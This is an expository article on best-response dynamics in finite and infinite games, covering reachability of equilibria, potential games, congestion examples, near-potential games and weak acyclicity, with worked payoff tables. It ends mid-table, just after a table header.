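# Best-response dynamics and reachability: which equilibria players can get to by changing their actions one at a time

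## What is a best-response path, and what does it mean to reach an equilibrium?

Best-response dynamics models how people or firms arrive at a stable pattern of behaviour. The players of a game start from some combination of actions. One player looks at what the others are doing and switches to the action that is best for them in response. Then another player does the same, and so on. If they reach a combination where nobody can gain by switching, play stops, and that combination is a Nash equilibrium. Roughgarden (2016), in *Best-Response Dynamics*, a lecture on algorithmic game theory, describes the process as a search for such an equilibrium. Many games have several equilibria, and which one the players reach can depend on where they start and who moves when. In some games the search can fail because the players keep switching forever without reaching an equilibrium, even though one exists.

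Cournot described this process in 1838, before game theory existed, in *Researches into the Mathematical Principles of the Theory of Wealth*. He imagined two owners of identical springs who supply the same market. They take turns adjusting their output, each choosing the amount that earns the most given the other's current output. The adjustments get smaller with each step, and the two outputs converge to a point where neither owner wants to change.

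### Profiles, deviations and responses

A finite game consists of *players* numbered 1 to $n$, a finite set $A_i$ of *actions* for each player $i$, and a *payoff* to every player for every combination of actions. A *profile* $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$ lists one action $a_i$ from $A_i$ for every player $i$. Almost every definition below compares one player's options while the others' actions stay fixed, so $a_{-i}$ denotes the actions of everyone except player $i$, and $u_i(a_i, a_{-i})$ denotes player $i$'s payoff.

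A *unilateral deviation* changes exactly one player's action, taking the profile from $(a_i, a_{-i})$ to $(b_i, a_{-i})$. The new action $b_i$ is a *better response* if it gives player $i$ a strictly higher payoff than the current action, so that $u_i(b_i, a_{-i}) > u_i(a_i, a_{-i})$. It is a *best response* if its payoff is at least as high as that of any other action, so that $u_i(b_i, a_{-i}) \geq u_i(c_i, a_{-i})$ for every $c_i$ in $A_i$. A best response need not be a better response. A player whose current action is already a best response has no better response, and switching to another action that ties for best gains nothing.

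In a *pure Nash equilibrium*, every player plays a best response and nobody randomises. Every finite game has an equilibrium if players may randomise, but many have no pure equilibrium. From here on, "equilibrium" means a pure Nash equilibrium unless stated otherwise. An equilibrium is *strict* if every player would do worse by deviating alone.

The *best-response graph* has a point for every profile. In *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics*, Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2023) draw an arrow from profile $a$ to profile $b$ when the two differ in one player's action, that player's action in $b$ is a best response, and the player strictly prefers $b$ to $a$. A *best-response path* follows the arrows. The *reachable set* of a profile $a$, written $R(a)$, contains every equilibrium where some best-response path from $a$ ends.

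### The stag hunt as a graph

Two hunters each choose between hunting stag and hunting hare. A hunter can catch a hare alone, but a stag is worth more and takes both hunters to catch. *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001), which takes the story from Rousseau, sets the payoffs as follows, with player 1's first in each cell.

| | Player 2: stag | Player 2: hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
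| **Player 1: hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Both matched profiles are strict equilibria: a hunter who deserts the stag drops from 4 to 3, and a hunter who gives up hares while the other keeps at them drops from 3 to 0. At the two mismatched profiles both players want to change. The whole graph has four points and four arrows, with player 1 moving vertically and player 2 horizontally:

```
(stag, stag)  <---  (stag, hare)
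     ^                   |
     |                   v
(hare, stag)  --->  (hare, hare)
```

In the top right corner, player 1 hunts stag and player 2 hunts hare. If player 1 moves first, they switch to hare, the best reply to hare, which raises their payoff from 0 to 3, and play reaches hare-hare. If player 2 moves first, they switch to stag, the best reply to stag, which raises their payoff from 3 to 4, and play reaches stag-stag. So $R(\text{stag}, \text{hare})$ contains both equilibria, and the order of moves determines which one the players reach. The bottom left corner is the same with the players' roles swapped, so when player 1 moves first, play reaches hare-hare from the top right corner and stag-stag from the bottom left.

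The arrows depend only on which of two payoffs is larger, so the graph would be the same if the stag were worth 400 to each hunter. Skyrms points out that a cautious player who thinks the other equally likely to do either would hunt hare, because hare yields 3 for certain and stag yields 2 on average. The graph doesn't reflect this caution either, because a player who best-responds reacts to what the other is doing now and makes no forecast.

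### No path leaves an equilibrium

If only strictly improving moves count, no best-response path leaves an equilibrium in any game, because by definition no player at an equilibrium can strictly gain by changing their action alone. This is why neither equilibrium of the stag hunt has an arrow leading out of it. Two hunters at hare-hare stay there, although both would be better off at stag-stag, because both would have to switch and whoever switches first falls from 3 to 0. Skyrms finds much the same in models of large populations. When nearly everyone in these models hunts hare, hunting hare gives the highest payoff, and a large class of adaptive processes returns the population to the state where everyone does.

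A path of strict improvements therefore cannot lead from one equilibrium to another. People who speak of players moving between equilibria may mean that several equilibria are reachable from a start outside equilibrium, as from the mismatched corners of the stag hunt. But an equilibrium can exist and still be unreachable from a given start. Neary (2026), in *On the equilibrium lattice of supermodular games*, gives a six-player game with four equilibria and a starting profile from which best-response paths lead to three of them and never to the fourth.

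Or they may be counting moves that leave the player's payoff unchanged. Suppose hares were worthless, so that hunting hare always gave a payoff of 0. Hare-hare would still be an equilibrium, since neither hunter could gain by switching alone, but it would no longer be strict. Player 1 could switch to stag without loss, and player 2 would then gain 4 by following. The pair would have moved from one equilibrium to another without either player accepting a lower payoff. No such path leads back, because stag-stag is strict.

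Papers differ on whether a best-response path can include moves between equally good actions, so a claim about such paths can be true in one paper and false in another. *On Signed Network Games with Binary Actions* (2025) allows these moves, so players can leave every non-strict equilibrium. In *Preference graphs*, Biggar and Shames (2025) draw a tie as two arrows, one in each direction. *Swim till You Sink* (2024), which uses a similar convention, includes a game with an equilibrium that players can leave through a single tie and need never return to.

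Players who follow best responses stay in a strict equilibrium once they reach it. They leave only if someone makes a mistake or an outsider intervenes.

### Better responses and best responses

The *better-response graph*, which Biggar and Shames call the preference graph, has an arrow for every strictly improving move, not just for moves to a best response. It has the same points as the best-response graph, all of its arrows and often some more. The equilibria are the same in both graphs, because a player who can improve can also do so by switching to a best response. When each player has only two actions, the graphs are the same, since there is only one other action to switch to.

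With a third action they can come apart. Apt and Simon (2012), in *A Classification of Weakly Acyclic Games*, give this example, in which the row player's payoff comes first:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 2 | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Middle** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

The only equilibrium is (top, left). If play starts at (middle, centre), the row player can raise their payoff from 1 to 2 by moving to top. The column player then has 0 and could get 2 by choosing left or 1 by choosing right. Left is the best response and leads to the equilibrium. But right is also an improvement, and if the column player chooses it, the row player can go from 0 to 1 by returning to middle. The column player can then go from 0 to 1 by returning to centre, although left would give 2, and this brings play back to (middle, centre). The better-response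 graph therefore contains a cycle, but the best-response graph does not.

Better responses can sometimes lead players to an equilibrium when best responses do not. Biggar and Shames give a two-player game of pure conflict in which a better-response path runs from every profile to the single equilibrium, but the best-response graph also contains a loop of four profiles with no exit. To leave that loop, a player has to switch to an action that is better than the current one but not the best available. Which graph suits a given case depends on what we think the players can work out, because a player can find a better action with one favourable comparison but has to check every alternative to find the best one.

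### Reaching an equilibrium and converging to one

An arrow shows that a player would gain by switching actions, but that player may not get to move. The *revision order* is the rule that determines who may change their action at each step. It can be a fixed rotation, a random draw, or the choice of an outsider, whom Apt and Simon call a scheduler. At each step, the scheduler names a player who could do better, and that player chooses a new action. Some models also let several players move at once.

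An equilibrium is *reachable* from a profile if some path leads there. Play *converges* from that profile if every path the revision order permits ends at an equilibrium or, where the order is random, if play ends at one with probability 1. Convergence is a much stronger property than reachability. *On the Structure of Weakly Acyclic Games* (Fabrikant, Jaggard and Schapira, 2011) uses an example from internet routing to show how much the two can differ. Three network nodes send traffic to a common destination. Each has two sensible options: send directly, or relay through one particular neighbour (node 1 through node 3, node 3 through node 2, node 2 through node 1). Relaying is better than sending directly if the neighbour relays to a node that sends directly, and worse if the neighbour sends directly. If all three relay, the traffic circles among them and never arrives. The only equilibrium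 is for all three to send directly.

Suppose nodes 1 and 3 relay and node 2 sends directly.

1. Node 3 gains by switching to direct, because its neighbour, node 2, is not relaying.
2. Only node 1 now relays, and two nodes have a profitable move. If node 1 takes its turn, it switches to direct and play has reached the equilibrium. If node 2 takes its turn instead, it starts to relay through node 1.
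3. In the latter case node 1 then switches to direct, which leaves node 2 as the only one relaying. This is the situation of step 2 again with the labels shifted, and nodes 2 and 3 both have a profitable move.

If the nodes take turns in the repeating order 3, 2, 1, play cycles through six profiles and never reaches the equilibrium, even though every node gets its turn and every move is a best response. The equilibrium is one move away at three points in each cycle. If a coin flip instead decides which node moves whenever two could gain, the chance of missing the equilibrium at all three points is 1 in 8, and the chance of still cycling after ten cycles is about one in a billion.

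Choosing the mover at random, as with the coin, leads play to an equilibrium with probability 1 if some path leads to an equilibrium from every profile and each player has a fixed positive chance of being the one to move at each step. Because there are finitely many profiles, there are a number of steps $L$ and a probability $q > 0$ such that play from any profile reaches an equilibrium within $L$ steps with probability at least $q$. The probability that play has not reached one after $mL$ steps is then at most $(1-q)^m$, which shrinks to zero as $m$ grows. This argument puts no useful limit on how long play takes, since $q$ may be tiny.

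Simultaneous moves can keep players from reaching an equilibrium, even in the stag hunt. If both hunters respond at once from (stag, hare), player 1 switches to hare and player 2 to stag, so they are still mismatched. If they keep moving together, they swap actions forever. Jaggard, Schapira and colleagues (2015) prove a more general result in *Dynamics at the Boundary of Game Theory and Distributed Computing*. In any game with unique best responses and at least two equilibria, if any set of players may move together, there is a starting profile and a schedule under which every player moves infinitely often and play never settles.

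Randomness removes this obstacle too. Johnston and colleagues use a rule called *best response with inertia*, under which each player independently responds with some probability and otherwise keeps their current action. If each hunter responds with probability one half, then at each step from a mismatched profile, both switch actions with probability one quarter, neither does with probability one quarter, and exactly one does with probability one half. When exactly one switches, they reach an equilibrium and the process ends. This eventually happens, but which of the two equilibria they reach is random.

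Heinrich, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games*, note that a game can have both an equilibrium and a cluster of other profiles that no best response leaves. Players who enter the cluster stay there under any order of single moves, including a random one. In potential games, by contrast, each profile has a number whose changes track the gain of whichever player deviates. Players in these games reach an equilibrium as long as everyone who could gain eventually gets a turn, though the order of moves can affect which equilibrium they reach.

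## Why must every path end at an equilibrium in a potential game?

A potential function gives each profile a number, the potential, which rises whenever a player switches to a better response. Players who keep improving therefore never return to a profile they have left. A finite game has a finite number of profiles, so eventually no player can improve, and the players are at an equilibrium.

Monderer and Shapley developed the theory in *Potential Games* (1996). They defined several kinds of potential, which differ in how closely the potential must follow the players' payoffs.

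### Exact, ordinal and generalized ordinal potentials

Suppose player $i$ deviates from $a_i$ to $b_i$ while the others stay put. Write $\Delta u_i = u_i(b_i, a_{-i}) - u_i(a_i, a_{-i})$ for the change in that player's payoff and $\Delta\Phi$ for the change in the potential. The function $\Phi$ is

- an *exact potential* if $\Delta\Phi = \Delta u_i$ for every deviation by every player;
- an *ordinal potential* if $\Delta\Phi > 0$ whenever $\Delta u_i > 0$, and only then;
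- a *generalized ordinal potential* if $\Delta\Phi > 0$ whenever $\Delta u_i > 0$, but the potential may also change when the player's payoff does not.

Every exact potential is ordinal, and every ordinal potential is generalized ordinal.

The stag hunt has an exact potential of 3 at hare-hare, 1 at stag-stag and 0 at the two mismatched profiles. From (stag, hare), player 1 gains 3 by switching to hare, and the potential rises from 0 to 3. If player 2 switches to stag instead, player 2 gains 1 and the potential rises from 0 to 1. Hare-hare has a higher potential than stag-stag, although both players earn less there. The change in potential equals the mover's gain and excludes the move's effect on the other player, so the potential does not measure how well off the players are.

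Any of these potentials gives a finite game the *finite improvement property*, which means that every sequence of better responses ends after finitely many steps. Let $a^0, a^1, a^2, \dots$ be such a sequence. Each step strictly benefits the player who moves, so $\Phi(a^0) < \Phi(a^1) < \Phi(a^2) < \dots$, and no profile can appear twice. In a game with $h$ profiles, the sequence therefore has at most $h-1$ steps. If it is continued until no player has a better response, it ends at an equilibrium. Best-response paths are also sequences of better responses, so they end at an equilibrium too.

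Monderer and Shapley also proved the converse: every finite game with the finite improvement property has a generalized ordinal potential. One such potential, $\Phi(a)$, is the number of profiles from which some improving path leads to $a$, counting $a$ itself. If a better response leads from $a$ to $b$, every profile counted in $\Phi(a)$ is also counted in $\Phi(b)$. The profile $b$ is counted in $\Phi(b)$ but not in $\Phi(a)$, because an improving path from $b$ back to $a$ would complete a cycle that the players could repeat forever. So $\Phi(b) > \Phi(a)$.

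The converse does not extend to ordinal potentials, because of ties. In this game the row player's payoff comes first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |

Players who start at (top, left) can improve only by moving to (bottom, left), then (bottom, right), then (top, right), where they stop. An ordinal potential would have to rise at each step. But the column player is indifferent between (top, left) and (top, right), so the potential would also have to be equal at the two ends of the path, which is impossible. A generalized ordinal potential can take the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 along the path.

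### A test for an exact potential

We can test whether a game has an exact potential by looking at two players at a time. Suppose each of them switches between two actions while everyone else's action stays fixed. The first player switches, then the second, then the first switches back, and then the second switches back. Monderer and Shapley proved that a game has an exact potential if and only if, for every such four-step cycle, the changes in the mover's payoff sum to zero.

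If a potential $\Phi$ exists, the movers' payoff changes around a four-step cycle must sum to zero, because the sum equals the total change in $\Phi$ on a round trip. Conversely, suppose the sum is zero around every such cycle. Give some starting profile the potential 0, and let the potential of any other profile be the sum of the movers' payoff changes on the way there. This works only if the sum doesn't depend on the order in which the players move. It doesn't, because swapping two consecutive movers changes the sum by the total around one four-step cycle, which is zero.

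In the stag hunt, starting from stag-stag, player 1 loses 1 by switching to hare, player 2 gains 3 by following, player 1 loses 3 by returning to stag, and player 2 gains 1 by returning too, so the changes add up to zero. In matching pennies, one player wins a coin from the other if their coins match and loses one if they don't. Whoever is losing can gain 2 by turning their coin over, and four such moves bring both coins back to where they started, for a total gain of 8.

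A game can fail this test and still have the finite improvement property. If we double player 1's payoffs in the stag hunt, the four changes become $-2$, $3$, $-6$ and $1$, which add up to $-4$, but every arrow in the graph keeps its direction. The altered game has a *weighted potential*, which requires $\Delta u_i = w_i\,\Delta\Phi$ with a positive weight $w_i$ for each player. Player 1's weight here is 2.

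### Congestion games and the three drivers

Rosenthal found an important class of games with exact potentials in *A Class of Games Possessing Pure-Strategy Nash Equilibria* (1973). In a *congestion game*, each player chooses one or more resources, such as the roads along a route. When $k$ players use resource $r$, each of them pays $c_r(k)$. Everyone wants to pay as little as possible. If $n_r(a)$ players use resource $r$ in profile $a$, Rosenthal's potential is

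$$\Phi(a) = \sum_r \sum_{k=1}^{n_r(a)} c_r(k).$$

For each road, $\Phi$ sums the costs its users would have faced on arrival if they had arrived one after another. When a driver leaves a road $r$ with $n$ users, that road's sum loses its last term, $c_r(n)$, which is the driver's old cost. When the driver joins a road $r'$ that had $m$ users, that road's sum gains $c_{r'}(m+1)$, which is the driver's new cost. The change in $\Phi$ therefore equals the change in the driver's own cost. Because these are costs, improving moves lower $\Phi$, and $-\Phi$ is an exact potential in the sense defined above. The argument relies on all users of a road facing the same cost. Monderer and Shapley later showed that every finite game with an exact potential has the same structure as some congestion game.

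Suppose three drivers each choose between road A and road B. When $k$ drivers take the same road, the trip takes each of them $k$ minutes on road A or $2k$ minutes on road B.

| Drivers on A | Drivers on B | Cost to each on A | Cost to each on B | Potential | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | – | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 | 9 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 | 6 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 | 9 |
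| 0 | 3 | – | 6 | 2 + 4 + 6 = 12 | 18 |

With two drivers on A and one on B, everyone pays 2. A driver who switched from A to B would pay 4, and the driver on B would pay 3 after switching to A, so nobody switches. There are three such equilibria, one for each choice of the driver on B, and all have potential 5. In every other arrangement, at least one driver would pay less by switching roads.

Now let driver 1 start on A and drivers 2 and 3 on B, where the potential is 7. Driver 1 pays 1 and would pay 6 on B, so driver 1 stays. Drivers 2 and 3 each pay 4 and would pay 2 on A. As soon as either of them switches, the drivers are at an equilibrium, with either driver 2 or driver 3 alone on B. They can't reach the equilibrium with driver 1 alone on B, although its potential is just as low, because driver 1 would have to leave A and pay more. A lower potential than the start is therefore necessary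 for an equilibrium to be reachable, but not sufficient.

If all three drivers start on the same road, they can reach any of the three equilibria. If they start on A, any of them can be the first to leave. If they start on B, one driver moves to A and then one of the other two follows, so any of the three can be the one who stays on B.

These guarantees depend on the drivers moving one at a time. If all three start on A and respond at once, each moves to B expecting to pay 2, and each pays 6. They then all go back to A, expecting to pay 1, and pay 3. They keep switching roads together forever. Ashkenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb (2025), in *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games*, proved that this kind of alternation is usual in two-player potential games with random payoffs and many actions. Players who always respond simultaneously soon alternate between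 two profiles, each one deviation away from the same two equilibria. Hunters in the stag hunt do the same if they start with mismatched actions. In the paper's simulations with three or more players, play quickly reached an equilibrium with high probability, so the drivers' endless switching does not seem to be typical of three-player potential games.

### Potentials for best responses only

If players always choose a best response, the potential doesn't need to rise with every better response. Voorneveld (2000), in *Best-response potential games*, introduced a weaker kind of function for this purpose. A *best-response potential* $P$ has the property that, whatever the others do, the actions of player $i$ that maximise $P$ are exactly that player's best responses:

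$$\arg\max_{a_i} P(a_i, a_{-i}) = \arg\max_{a_i} u_i(a_i, a_{-i}).$$

$P$ rises whenever a player switches from an action that is not a best response to one that is. By the same argument as before, best-response paths in a finite game end at an equilibrium. But $P$ can fall when a player improves their payoff without playing a best response, and as Clempner (2015) points out, such games can have infinite improvement paths.

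Apt and Simon's three-by-three game from the previous section is an example. Its better-response graph contains a cycle, so it has no generalized ordinal potential. But it does have a best-response potential:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| **Middle** | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| **Bottom** | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The largest number in each column marks the row player's best response, and the largest number in each row marks the column player's. The cycle reaches (top, right) when the column player moves from centre to right for a small gain. That move lowers $P$ from 3 to 1, and a player who always plays a best response never makes it.

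Best-response potentials also arise in economic models. Bervoets and Faure (2018), in *Stability in Games with Continua of Equilibria*, study people on a network who each decide how much effort $x_i$ to put into something that also benefits their neighbours, such as gathering information. Person $i$ gets $b(x_i + \delta s_i) - c x_i$, where $s_i$ is the neighbours' total effort, $\delta$ measures how well their effort substitutes for one's own, $c$ is the cost per unit of effort and $b$ is an increasing function with diminishing returns. Bervoets and Faure choose units so that someone with idle neighbours would provide 1, which makes the best response $1 - \delta s_i$, or 0 if that is negative. The function

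$$P(x) = \sum_i x_i - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i x_i^2 - \tfrac{\delta}{2}\sum_i x_i s_i$$

has the same maximiser for each person. Its slope in $x_i$ is $1 - x_i - \delta s_i$, which is zero at the best response when that is positive. But $P$ takes no account of the exact shape of $b$, so it isn't an exact potential for this game.

For two neighbours with $\delta = 1$, every split $(\alpha, 1-\alpha)$ of one unit of effort is an equilibrium, and $P$ equals $\tfrac12$ at all of them. If both start at 0, whoever moves first contributes the whole unit and play stops, so best responses from there cannot reach the equal split. As with the drivers, the potential shows that play will end, but not which equilibrium it will reach.

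### Infinite games

Both neighbours in this example have infinitely many actions, so the finite argument for an equilibrium fails, because players can keep finding new profiles forever. But if a game has a bounded exact potential, then for any $\varepsilon > 0$ some profile has a potential within $\varepsilon$ of the least upper bound. That profile is an approximate equilibrium, because any player's gain from deviating would raise the potential by the same amount, which can't be more than $\varepsilon$. *Equilibria and Approximate Equilibria in Infinite Potential Games* (Voorneveld, 1996) examines when such approximate equilibria, or true ones, exist if some players have infinitely many actions.

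Ruling out cycles of best responses guarantees much less. Kukushkin (2014), in *Cournot tatonnement and potentials*, notes that a two-player game without such cycles can still lack an equilibrium, even when payoffs are continuous and the action sets are compact (for sets of numbers, this means bounded and including their endpoints).

In one example, two players each set a hand on a clock face. Player 1 wants to point where player 2 points, and player 2 wants to be ahead of player 1 by a fixed angle that is an irrational fraction of the full circle. Each player's payoff falls steadily with the distance from their target. No equilibrium exists because the hands can't coincide and be apart at the same time. If the players take turns, player 1 catches up, player 2 moves ahead by the same angle, and so on around the clock. Play never settles, but it also never cycles back to an earlier profile,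 because no whole number of these steps adds up to a whole number of full circles.

Kukushkin replaces the numerical potential with a *Cournot potential*, a ranking of profiles in which every best-response improvement leads to a higher-ranked profile. He considers Voorneveld's definition too demanding because it also requires ties between equally good actions, though these don't affect whether best-response improvements can cycle. The four-profile game with the tie above has a Cournot potential but no best-response potential, for the same reason it has no ordinal potential.

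For infinite games, Kukushkin also requires that if a sequence of ever higher-ranked profiles converges, its limit ranks above the profile where the sequence began. If the action sets are compact and best responses always exist, a Cournot potential with this property guarantees an equilibrium. The clock game cannot have such a potential because the hands come back arbitrarily close to their starting position. Some sequence of later profiles therefore converges to the starting profile, which would have to rank above itself.

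Convergence requires more assumptions. Suppose that the ranking is lower semicontinuous (a profile above a given rank stays above it after any small enough change) and that the best-response correspondences are upper hemicontinuous (best responses vary without sudden gaps). Kukushkin proves that some best-response path then converges to the set of equilibria from every start. With two players, every infinite best-response path converges to this set, but an example by Powell shows that this can fail with three.

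### Gradual change and mixed strategies

Players may also shift gradually between actions. Let $x$ list a mixed strategy for each player, meaning the probabilities with which the player chooses each action. In *continuous best-response dynamics*, everyone keeps moving their strategy towards a current best response:

$$\dot{x} \in \mathrm{BR}(x) - x.$$

Here $\dot{x}$ is the rate of change of $x$, and $\mathrm{BR}(x)$ is the set of best responses, which can have more than one member. We can also interpret $x$ as the shares of large populations that use each action, with a small fraction of people revising at any moment. All players adjust at once, but unlike the drivers who jump together, they raise the expected potential $U(x)$. In a very short time each player moves only a little, and the effects of these small moves add up:

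$$\frac{dU}{dt} = \sum_i \big[\,U(\mathrm{BR}_i(x), x_{-i}) - U(x)\,\big] \geq 0.$$

The new difficulty is that play could stop at a mixed equilibrium. Swenson, Murray and Kar (2017), in *On Best-Response Dynamics in Potential Games*, show that it almost never does. They illustrate the problem with a game in which both players get 1 if both choose A, 2 if both choose B, and 0 otherwise. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be their probabilities of choosing B. The expected payoff, which is also the potential, works out as

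$$U(x_1, x_2) = \tfrac{2}{3} + 3\left(x_1 - \tfrac{1}{3}\right)\left(x_2 - \tfrac{1}{3}\right).$$

At $(\tfrac13, \tfrac13)$ both players are indifferent, so this is a mixed equilibrium. But it is only a saddle point of the potential, which rises if both players choose B more often or both choose it less often, and falls if one chooses B more often and the other less often.

Suppose player 1 starts by always choosing A and player 2 starts at $x_2 = 0.5$. Player 1 shifts towards B and player 2 towards A, and both reach $\tfrac13$, the mixed equilibrium, at the same moment. If player 2 starts at 0.51 instead, player 1 passes $\tfrac13$ while player 2 is still above it. Player 2 then turns back towards B, and they converge to both choosing B. If player 2 starts at 0.49, they converge to both choosing A. The starting points that lead to the mixed equilibrium form two line segments in the square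 of starting points, and these have no area. Of the rest of the square, five sixths leads to both choosing B and one sixth to both choosing A.

Swenson and colleagues prove that in almost every potential game, play converges to a pure equilibrium from almost every start. "Almost every start" means that the exceptional starting points have zero volume in the space of mixed profiles, so a randomly chosen start has probability zero of being an exception. "Almost every potential game" applies the same idea to the numbers that define a game. Potential games have zero volume among all games, so a result about almost all games could fail for every potential game. A companion paper therefore measures the exceptions within potential games, and separately within the narrower classes of exact potential games and games where everyone has the same payoff.

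The proof starts with mixed equilibria where players use all their actions. Near such an equilibrium, the potential differs from its equilibrium value by at most a multiple of the squared distance to the equilibrium, and it rises over time at a rate at least proportional to that distance. If play converges to the equilibrium, the square root of the remaining gap in potential must shrink at least at some fixed rate, so the gap closes in finite time. But in finite time the dynamics cannot move a set of starting points with positive volume into a set with zero volume, such as a single point, so the starting points that lead to the equilibrium have zero volume. For mixed equilibria where players leave some actions unused, Swenson and colleagues project the dynamics onto a smaller game without those actions and use a similar argument.

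They also prove that from almost every start, the distance to the set of equilibria shrinks exponentially, as Harris had conjectured. The exceptions rule out a single rate for all starts, because players who reach a mixed equilibrium can stay there for any length of time and then leave in different directions.

### Games that nearly have a potential

Most games fail the four-step test, at least slightly. In *Dynamics in Near-Potential Games*, Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo (2011) study how much of the guarantee still holds in a game close to one that passes. To compare two games, they calculate the difference between the mover's gains in the two games for each deviation. The largest absolute difference is the distance between the games, which they call the *maximum pairwise difference*. The conditions for an exact potential are linear equations in the payoffs, so finding the closest potential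 game is a convex optimisation problem, which computers can solve reliably. We can solve it by hand for a two-by-two game, where the distance to the closest potential game is the absolute four-step sum divided by four, because the best correction spreads the error evenly over the four deviations.

Let $\delta$ be the game's distance to the closest potential game and $h$ its number of profiles. An *$\varepsilon$-equilibrium* is a profile where no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating. Candogan and colleagues prove that if a randomly chosen player responds at each step, then with probability 1 play eventually enters the set of $\delta h$-equilibria and stays there.

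With probability 1, play ends up either at an equilibrium or in a group of profiles that it visits again and again. Every move within such a group belongs to a loop of at most $h$ improving moves. In the nearby potential game, the movers' gains around that loop would add up to zero, and each gain in the actual game differs from its counterpart there by at most $\delta$. The actual gains therefore add up to at most $\delta h$. Since they are all positive, no single gain exceeds $\delta h$.

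The factor $h$ makes this a weak guarantee for large games. A game with ten players and two actions each has 1,024 profiles. If no player can ever gain more than 1 by deviating, the theorem is informative only when $\delta$ is below about 0.001. The bound improves greatly if players ignore gains of $\delta$ or less. Every move they make then raises the potential of the nearby game, so play must stop at a profile where nobody can gain more than $\delta$.

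A small change in payoffs can make a large difference when a game is far from having an exact potential. Candogan and colleagues give an example in which $t$ is a number close to zero:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 0 | $t$, 2 |

If $t$ is slightly positive, every path ends at (bottom, right). If $t$ is slightly negative, the row player leaves (bottom, right) for top, the column player switches to left, the row player returns to bottom, the column player returns to right, and the cycle repeats forever. The column player gains 2 on each round by switching from left to right, so the path keeps returning to a profile that is far from equilibrium. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the four-step sum is about 4 whichever sign $t$ has, so $\delta$ is about 1 and $\delta h$ is about 4, which is more than any player in this game can gain.

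*An $\alpha$-Potential Game Approach to $N$-Player Stochastic Linear-Quadratic Differential Games* (2026) applies the same measure of closeness to games that unfold over time. It defines an *$\alpha$-potential* as a function whose change, whenever one player deviates, is within $\alpha$ of the change in that player's cost. At a profile that minimises this function, no player can lower their cost by more than $\alpha$ by deviating. This bound has no factor $h$, but it applies to minimisers of the function, and players who follow their own best responses may end up elsewhere.

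To estimate $\alpha$ for a particular game, we need to know why it lacks an exact potential. In *Decentralized Decision-Making among Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the reason is that vehicles respond to one another unequally. Vehicle $i$'s objective includes a term for its position relative to each other vehicle $j$, multiplied by a weight $\lambda_{ij}$. The game has an exact potential if $\lambda_{ij} = \lambda_{ji}$ for every pair. If not, replacing the two weights in each pair with their average gives a game that does, and changes the vehicles' objectives by an amount at most proportional to the sum of the differences $|\lambda_{ij} - \lambda_{ji}|$.

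*Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* (Bichler, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 2025) measures how close games come to having a potential. It splits the gains from all deviations into a part that comes from a potential and a *harmonic* part, in which the gains and losses available at each profile add up to zero. *Potentialness* is the size of the potential part divided by the sum of the two sizes. It is 1 for a game with an exact potential, such as the prisoner's dilemma, and 0 for matching pennies. The paper's version of the battle of the sexes, where two people want to spend the evening together but prefer different events, scores 0.94.

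They also generated a million random games for each of several combinations of players and actions. Average potentialness fell as the games grew. They then tested whether a learning algorithm converged in these games. In this algorithm, all players start with equal probabilities on their actions and simultaneously shift probability towards actions that do well. Among games with a strict equilibrium, the algorithm was more likely to converge when potentialness was higher. It rarely converged in games below 0.4 but did in most games above 0.6. It also converged in models of first-price and second-price auctions, which have fairly high potentialness. It did not converge in all-pay auctions, where losers also pay their bids. These auctions have very low potentialness, and they have no pure equilibrium when bidders know each other's valuations.

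These are statistical regularities for one family of learning rules, and a high or low score does not determine how best-response paths behave in a given game. The example with $t$ has a potentialness of about 0.41 whether $t$ is slightly above or slightly below zero, yet every path ends at an equilibrium in one case and none does in the other. This can happen because potentialness depends on the sizes of the gains, while a best-response path depends only on which action is best.

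## When does some path lead to an equilibrium, and where does play go if none does?

In a game with a potential, every improving path leads to an equilibrium, whoever moves and whichever improvement they choose. Many other games, called *weakly acyclic*, have at least one improving path from every profile to an equilibrium. Players in these games can cycle, but an equilibrium is always reachable, so players who move one at a time in a random order eventually reach one.

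Definitions of weak acyclicity differ slightly. *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young 1993) requires a path of best responses to a strict equilibrium. *Congestion Games with Player-Specific Payoff Functions* (Milchtaich 1996) also requires best responses but accepts any pure equilibrium. The definition above is from Fabrikant and colleagues, who call a game *weakly acyclic under best response* if best responses alone are enough to reach an equilibrium.

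### How weak acyclicity relates to other guarantees

We can line up five properties of a finite game so that each implies the next:

1. every better-response path ends at an equilibrium (the finite improvement property);
2. every best-response path ends at an equilibrium;
3. from every profile, some best-response path leads to an equilibrium;
4. from every profile, some better-response path leads to an equilibrium;
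5. an equilibrium exists.

None of these implications runs the other way. Apt and Simon's three-by-three game, which appeared earlier, has a cycle of better responses but none of best responses. In another game by Apt and Simon, even best responses can cycle, yet some best-response path leads to an equilibrium from every profile:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
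| **Bottom** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

From (top, left), the row player moves to bottom, the column player to centre, and the row player back to top. The column player now gets 0 and could get 1 by moving to either left or right. Right leads to the equilibrium (top, right), while left starts the cycle again. Only one player can improve at each of these profiles, so the order of moves makes no difference. Play never reaches the equilibrium if the column player always breaks the tie in favour of left, but it soon does if they toss a coin. Under Young's definition, this game isn't weakly acyclic, because its only equilibrium is not strict.

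The next game is matching pennies with a third action. Fabrikant and colleagues take it from *Payoff-Based Dynamics for Multiplayer Weakly Acyclic Games* (Marden, Young and colleagues, 2009).

| | Heads | Tails | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|
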